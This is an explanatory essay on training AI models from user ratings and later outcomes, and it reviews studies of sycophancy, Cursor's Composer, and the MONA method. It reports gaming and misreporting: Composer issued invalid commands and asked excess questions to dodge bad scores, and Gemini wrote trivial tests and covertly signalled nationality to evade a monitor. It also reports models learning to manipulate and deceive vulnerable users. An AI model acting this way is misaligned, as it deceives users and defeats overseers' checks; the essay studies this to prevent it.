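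Checking some of the simulated results against reality helped. Mao and colleagues took an agent already trained in the simulator, replayed a quarter of its later attempts in the working shop, and corrected the reward wherever the simulator had been wrong. The agent reached 53.5 per cent when they picked the attempts at random, and 61.0 per cent when they picked those where a correction was likely to change the training most. A computer can replay a purchase in moments, but to check a simulated outcome of advice about a lease or a medicine, a developer would have to ask the person months later what had happened.

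## What happened later to people who took AI advice or tutoring

The simulated customers in the shopping experiment learned at once whether they had bought the right television. People who ask a chatbot about a job or a marriage may not know for months whether the advice was good, and by then the developer has usually lost track of them. Researchers have tried to find out what happened by searching conversations for signs of harm and by running trials in which they question or test users again later.

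### Signs of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave the user holding false beliefs, making moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that relatives and government agents are conspiring against them, call a user's partner "toxic", or write the exact messages for a user to send to a lover. The researchers measured the risk of disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next.

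Other Claude models read the conversations. A small one discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as routine technical work. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as a mild distortion of beliefs, and confirming a delusion counts as a severe one. When the risk was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message.

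In a test, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human rating was "severe". The small model discarded just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

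Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Users seemed to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270. Many had sent a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted sending it.

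The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which they had adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs-up much less often than average to conversations in which they had acted against their own values.

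The method partly explains that drop. The model identified these cases largely by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The contrast is still informative because people who came back after a message had gone wrong were giving something close to a hindsight rating, whereas most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it and so had no reason to complain.

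The ratings can't show that people preferred the risky reply to a better one, because nobody offered them an alternative. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and people who rate may differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues stress that someone may act on Claude's advice, regret it and never return to say so. They could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so their figure of 0.018 per cent is probably too low. If one in ten people who regretted their actions came back to say so, the true figure would be 0.18 per cent. The ratings used in training would then not reflect the regret of the other nine, some of whom would have left a thumbs-up before things went wrong, like the man who lost his deposit.

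### A preference model that let the risky replies through

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples of these replies. As the samples grew, the share of disempowering replies among those picked should have risen if the model tended to score them higher than other replies, and fallen if it tended to score them lower.

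The share hardly changed. The preference model was therefore safer than users' ratings, which favoured risky conversations, but using it for training would have left the problem about as common as before. The model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

### Sycophantic advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people do. Reading transcripts can't establish this, so they randomly assigned people to sycophantic or critical replies.

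The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

The experiments had 2,405 participants. About two-thirds imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a single reply, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The other 800 discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. In both settings, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return for similar advice.

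The sycophantic replies also made participants who discussed a real quarrel 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21 to 28 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received critical ones.

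Cheng and colleagues measured both ratings and intentions immediately, and did not check whether anyone later apologised or whether the quarrels ended. Refusing to apologise is a mistake only if the person was at fault, which Reddit readers had decided for the imagined disputes but nobody had for the real ones. The study also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic.

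The earlier condition for honesty fails if gaming makes clients more likely to come back. Only agreement was varied here, whereas ChatGPT's April 2025 update changed several things at once. Agreement made people say they were more willing to return, though people don't always do what they say they will.

In a Stanford University news report (2026), Cheng worries that sycophantic advice will weaken people's social skills by helping them avoid friction with others. Cheng and another of the researchers, Cinoo Lee, worked on a longer trial that looked for such effects, which would take time to appear.

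### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The first group's version agreed with users, the second's stayed neutral and the third's challenged them. The fourth group had no sessions.

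Throughout the trial, participants found the sycophantic version more helpful and understanding than the others, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks, those who used it were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral version, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7.

The difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was only an exploratory measure. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by those around them. They were also no less humble about their own opinions. The drop could be the start of a more serious decline or a chance result among many measures, and only a longer trial could distinguish the two.

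The trial gives clearer evidence that people did not learn to see through flattery with experience. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. A company that relied on users' choices would probably have picked this version, much as OpenAI picked HH.

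### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Repeated ratings can correct a first impression when the appeal wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that try to befriend the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and rated it after each conversation.

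After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the friendlier versions, and the rest from people warming to the colder ones. A developer who compared them after one conversation would have chosen the version that users still preferred a month later, but would have overestimated its lead almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings were steadier and barely differed between friendlier and colder versions at any point.

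Meanwhile, people who used the friendlier versions grew more attached to them. They were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100 on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. But they came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

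This pattern is a problem for attempts to correct immediate ratings by rewarding return visits, because someone who enjoys a chatbot less each week but misses it more may still open it every day. Later ratings were a better guide here than the wish to return because they reflected the decline in enjoyment.

But ratings don't always fade with use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. 992 people completed the study and passed its checks. Their ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence each rose by about 0.14 points a session, or a little over half a point by the fifth day. The rise was similar whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, a summary of the user's questionnaire answers, or neither. Nobody measured whether the advice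 worked, so familiarity alone may explain the higher ratings.

Before the first session and after the last, the researchers also asked people how comfortable they were seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. Comfort fell in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

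The fall is hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot, and spending a week thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone less comfortable asking for help, even without a chatbot. The last measurement also came straight after the fifth session, so the fall may not have lasted.

### Advice that three in four people followed

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute waited longer, two to three weeks, to see what people did with a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most chose to discuss their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95 per cent of participants answered the follow-up questions.

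By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, 59.5 per cent said they had followed them. When the stakes were high, over 60 per cent still said they had followed the advice. These figures are self-reported.

Following the advice did not leave people measurably better off than chatting about hobbies. The researchers combined several questionnaires on mood and health into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group (95 per cent interval, 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

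Here the immediate result was slightly too negative. Talking about a problem can be less pleasant than talking about gardening, so a developer who rewarded chatbots for how happy people were at the end of a conversation would steer the chatbots away from discussing problems.

Participants' stated intention to follow the advice predicted whether they did, and they were somewhat more likely to follow advice they found surprising. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not improve the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot had flattered them.

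The trial is reassuring about ordinary use, with some limits. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies to 22 participants before they saw them. Most people discussed fairly mild problems, and only once. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. And a well-being score after three weeks is weak evidence of whether someone was right to change careers.

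### Maths pupils on the next topic

Tutoring is easier to evaluate because a later test has right answers. Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). A pupil who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

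| Result | LearnLM with a human checking | Human tutor | Written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Correct on at least one later try on the same topic | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

Like the follow-on courses at the Air Force Academy, the last row shows whether early gains lasted, but on a smaller scale. Here the good early results did carry over, though the later benefit was smaller. LearnLM's lead over written hints fell from 28 percentage points on the second try to 10 on the next topic, and the human tutors' lead from 26 points to less than 5.

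Pupils tutored by LearnLM and pupils tutored by humans did almost equally well at first, but on the next topic the LearnLM pupils were 5.5 points ahead. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, so LearnLM and the human tutors may be equally good. The delay was also short, because pupils went straight from one topic to the next.

Only 27 pupils answered the survey. They rated tutoring 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and hints 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tutors' corrections suggest how ratings might have been misleading in a larger trial. Tutors accepted about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes. They most often stepped in to fix the pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had found the answer and wanted to move on.

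A model trained on pupils' approval might learn to stop asking the extra questions. If those questions prepare pupils for the next topic, the model would then become more popular but teach less. Braga and colleagues explain the low ratings of good teachers at Bocconi in the same way. The trial didn't test whether this would happen, and the tutors may have been right that some of the questions were only annoying.

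The human checking may also have mattered. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* acknowledges that other studies have found harm from AI tutors that lacked teaching safeguards. In the best-known experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had school students practise maths with AI and then sit an exam without it. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse in the exam than students who practised without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely prevented this loss.

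### How often the rating misleads

No one has measured how often immediate ratings mislead across all uses of chatbots. The trials can't be used to estimate this, because researchers choose situations where they expect a problem. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise.

Users had visibly adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of Claude conversations, and they tended to rate such conversations well. This is the closest estimate of how often AI misleads people in conversations they rate well. It equals about one conversation in 2,000, or 48,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who are misled leave no sign of it in the transcript.

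An average over all conversations also hides large differences between uses. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations were about software, where users can often run the code and see whether it works. Ratings are least trustworthy for advice about other people, where the user wants to hear that they are right and the other person isn't there to disagree. In both Cheng's and Ibrahim's experiments, people preferred the version that agreed with them, and it left them less willing to make amends or less content with their friends.

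People's first ratings of AI companions matched the version they went on preferring but overstated its appeal. In tutoring, a pupil's quick success was a good sign if the pupil had done the thinking, but a bad sign if the chatbot had done it for them. The evidence so far shows neither lasting harm nor lasting benefit from everyday AI advice about health or careers.

The average harms in these trials were small, but the longest trial lasted four weeks, which is too short to find out whether someone should have left their spouse or their job.

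## Training on later outcomes: coding assistants and the case for short horizons

Nobody training a chatbot can wait years to learn whether its marriage advice was right. But programmers find out much sooner whether a coding suggestion worked, and their editing software can record what they do with it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published detailed accounts of training its models on those records.

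Cursor's Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next and shows the guess as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company trains Tab on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

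0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when p is below 25 per cent. After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If Tab had as many chances to make suggestions as before, programmers accepted about the same number (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Pressing Tab is still an immediate rating, because it shows only that the code looked right before anyone ran it. Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code, and it gets slightly later feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the updated version, all in about five hours.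 Users usually respond within an hour of an edit.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the full formula for the reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. In a trial on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Cursor originally threw out any training example in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command, so invalid commands could never lower the model's score. Composer then began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. To see why, suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1. A genuine attempt at a task with a 20 per cent chance of success earns −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts rarer, and invalid commands replace them because nothing discourages those. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

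Composer could also ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, and it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking another one was never the worse choice. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward. Both times, the score improved because it left out difficult cases, much as a hospital could improve its readmission figures by not formally admitting patients who came back.

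Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving. Yet they caught the excess questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, which works only if the gaming affects something the company already tracks.

Cursor also tracks a slower measure, which Heule and Katz described in April 2026 in *Continually improving our agent harness*. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of the AI's code that remains in a user's project after fixed intervals. The company uses it to compare versions of the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Chai and OpenAI similarly used return rates to choose between versions of a chatbot. Code may remain only because nobody has looked at it since, so code with a security hole counts as a success until someone finds the flaw.

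### Learning from the user's next message

For chatbots in general, the closest thing to an edit is the user's next message, which may report that the code crashed or that the answer ignored an instruction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on these messages without asking anyone for a rating:

1. They take a prompt x, the response y and the user's next message o.
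2. They show the model the prompt again, this time with the user's next message added, and measure how likely the model would now be to write each word of the original response.
3. They compare this with how likely each word was when the model saw only the prompt.
4. Training makes a word more likely if seeing the message raised its probability, and less likely if seeing the message lowered it.

The score for each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) is

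log [ P(word | x, o, earlier words) / P(word | x, earlier words) ]

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of "water" fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its score would be log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. When the next message is about something else, the scores are close to zero.

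Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several open models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, which collects conversations where users reacted to the responses. They also trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After chosen conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
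| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| Following explicit instructions | 83.9% | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| Creative writing | 13.7% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Knowledge questions | 62.5% | 63.3% | 62.4% |

The gains were small, but they came from data that companies mostly discard. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 per cent on hard maths and coding. None of these tests measures whether anyone was better off for following the model's advice.

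The method also adapts a model quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 exchanges. Someone who likes being agreed with could presumably train the model just as fast. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may encourage misleading responses in this way, and that the method has no way to separate good influences from bad ones.

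### Polite thanks for a failure

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model learns from users' reactions every night for weeks. The model was very small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and attempted 30 purchases a day for simulated users in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on purchases it had never practised.

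When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to rate each attempt from the user's reaction. One version mistook politeness for approval. When a shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, it gave the attempt the top rating. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after a single night of training on its ratings.

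An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread only 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Clear approval was so rare that the model had only about two lessons a day, compared with more than 20 when the judge was given the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

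Reading reactions correctly didn't help when users didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the model had done what they asked. In 80 per cent of the conversations that the improved reader accepted, the model had failed, and the customer had usually thanked it sincerely. This is the credence-good problem again, since customers' reactions can't reflect information they never had. A larger model trained on these reactions saw its score on airline tasks fall from 25 to 2 per cent, while the score of one trained on true outcomes rose from 28 to 35 per cent.

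These results may not apply to larger models or subtler tasks. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of giving up, and in a run that "collapsed" it had almost stopped buying. The first night is still fairly strong evidence that bad lessons do harm, because every run started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that relied on readers, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those runs ended with scores of 3 or less.

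Kongsilp's results also cast doubt on how companies interpret silence. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the AI did its job, but in Kongsilp's improved reader, moving on without comment counts as no evidence either way. Cursor's view is more reasonable for code that the user has just run than for advice about a lease.

### Why slow evidence rarely reaches the model

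Delay is a particular problem for Cursor's method, which needs examples from the same version of the model it is training. With a new version every five hours, a result that took 30 days to appear could arrive 144 versions late. Other methods can use older records. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved newer models by having them learn from users' reactions to the GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 responses in WildFeedback. But when they instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those old responses, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent.

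It is harder to tell which part of the work caused an outcome when the work is longer. If a programmer abandons a project after 40 responses because one of them was bad, penalising all 40 also discourages 39 that may have been fine. Random Chaos, a technology site, reports that later training of Composer involved attempts hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Cursor inserted corrective hints where the model had gone wrong to show it which part to change. This method requires a person or another model to find the mistake first.

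Many users never react. WildFeedback looked for conversations with feedback, but in about 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations the user never sent a second message. Silence can mean that the answer worked, that the user gave up, or that the damage hasn't happened yet.

Privacy is another obstacle. Cursor can measure its Keep Rate because its software has access to the user's code. To find out whether a chatbot's answer cost someone a deposit or made an illness worse, a company would need access to bank or medical records, or would have to ask the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent even when companies use only the conversations. Kongsilp studies small models partly because they can learn on users' own devices, without sending their reactions elsewhere.

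### A longer horizon can reward changing the user

CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, rewards a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. Another language model plays the user and continues the conversation, and the reply's score depends on how these continuations turn out. A clarifying question can therefore score highly even though it delays the answer. The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because simulating a person adds error.

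Even with perfect information about the future, a longer horizon can create a different problem. The more later events count, the more a model can gain by influencing them, and one way to get better ratings later is to change the person who gives them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a theory of this. The usual mathematics of training assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which the AI can alter. If the person judges each action as they feel at the time, training maximises

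R(action 1, θ₁) + R(action 2, θ₂) + R(action 3, θ₃) + …

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first theory and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, and it keeps growing. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system with a horizon of three or more steps does best by converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

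Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and can be permanently moved from one to the other. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, a long enough horizon always favours making the change.

A short horizon doesn't remove the problem, because some ways of influencing users raise the reward immediately. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system rewarded only for the next click will favor it. A longer horizon can capture the effects of that lost trust, which is one reason YouTube explored using one. But this works only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. If flattered users never leave or complain, a longer horizon makes flattery seem more valuable.

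Carroll and colleagues show that letting people judge everything in hindsight, once they know how things turned out, can be worse than having them judge earlier, because the AI may have changed them by then. Converted Bob approves of his conversion even after one step. Judging by Bob's original preferences protects him in this case, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have a reason to keep him one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and finds that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

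Later in 2024, Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, the kind of signal a thumbs-up provides (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, a random sample of 50 users' conversations would have about a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users.

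### MONA: short horizons with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train models for long tasks without rewarding them for influencing later scores. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model's training looks only one step ahead, and an overseer does the longer-term thinking:

1. The model takes one step, such as writing tests for a program.
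2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, scores how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what comes of it.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that score and any immediate reward.
4. The model takes its next step and gets a separate score, which has no effect on the score for the first.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first step to maximise

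r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where each r is the reward for one step and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's approval of the first step. The model can still carry out a long plan, but training favours only steps that the overseer considers useful.

Farquhar and colleagues use this to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, gaming that needs at least two steps working together. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three tests. Both methods used the same scores for each step, but only ordinary training let later scores affect earlier steps.

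In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for writing correct tests and then for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. It scored well, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Training with MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured score.

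In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A separate monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

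Ordinary training taught the model to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances reassuringly, because the data favoured Welsh applicants, but stressed how little money was left over when an English applicant had identical finances. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA-trained model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model performed about as well as possible without that information.

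The monitor does not explain the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still produced the hidden version. They suspect Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before they trained it.

The third test was a grid in which a program had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. A program with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then score twice. A program that looked one step ahead, guided by accurate approval scores, pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

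These results show that MONA can work when gaming requires preparation. They don't show how often such gaming happens in real products, because the researchers built all three tests to make it possible, and the two that used a language model had only two steps. MONA also can't stop gaming within one step. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering the person who rates its reply, or reduce the reward for the broken commands that Composer learned to issue.

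MONA also limits performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so a model trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because the gaming they knew of was still fairly easy to detect. They meant it for much more capable systems, whose plans people might not understand.

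### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might do better by seeing what a step leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test. They had a fixed copy of the model decide on each rewritten application, then used the decision to score the rewriting. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because a more positive or negative version influenced the copy's decision. Training one step at a time no longer prevented the gaming, because the score for the rewriting step now depended on the outcome.

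They see this as a weakness of hindsight ratings like those in RLHS, where raters see a simulated outcome before scoring advice. They think it is safer to have overseers predict the value of a step and to reduce sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers more help. Letting the AI play out the rest of a task in a simulator, much as CollabLLM does with a conversation, gives up most of MONA's protection, though the model still can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

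But an overseer who must predict outcomes can make the same mistake as the RLHS customers who believed the false claim about the television. Hindsight ratings corrected that mistake. In the loan test, however, the outcome measure rewarded the use of nationality, which the researchers wanted to prevent. Hindsight is therefore safer when the outcome measures what the user needs and the model has few ways to improve the measure without meeting that need.

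### Knowing the consequences and steering them

A developer can use outcomes to judge responses better without rewarding a model for the outcomes it causes. In the case of the man who lost his deposit after a chatbot told him he could break his lease, the developer could survey people who had asked about leases and might find that many lost money after answers that left out the notice period. Raters could then give lower scores to answers that omit it. The score wouldn't depend on what the next user does later, so training wouldn't reward the model for influencing that user's behaviour.

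Alternatively, the developer could score each answer by whether the user who received it complained within six months. An answer that mentioned the notice period would tend to score well, but so would one that convinced the man that losing the deposit was entirely his landlord's fault.

Farquhar and colleagues would allow overseers to commission whole research projects before deciding what to approve. They object mainly to using the outcome of the action the overseer is scoring. A survey also avoids some practical obstacles. It needs only a sample of people who agree to take part, and a lesson about notice periods remains useful after the model that gave the bad answer is no longer in use. But a survey is slower and will miss mistakes that are too rare or too personal to show up as a pattern.

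A single flattering answer from a chatbot can cause harm, so for chatbot advice, better-informed ratings are more useful than a shorter horizon. The case for short horizons is stronger for AI systems that work through many steps alone. Jackson and colleagues expect future coding agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That judgement should be better informed, but the agent will also have had more chances to influence it.
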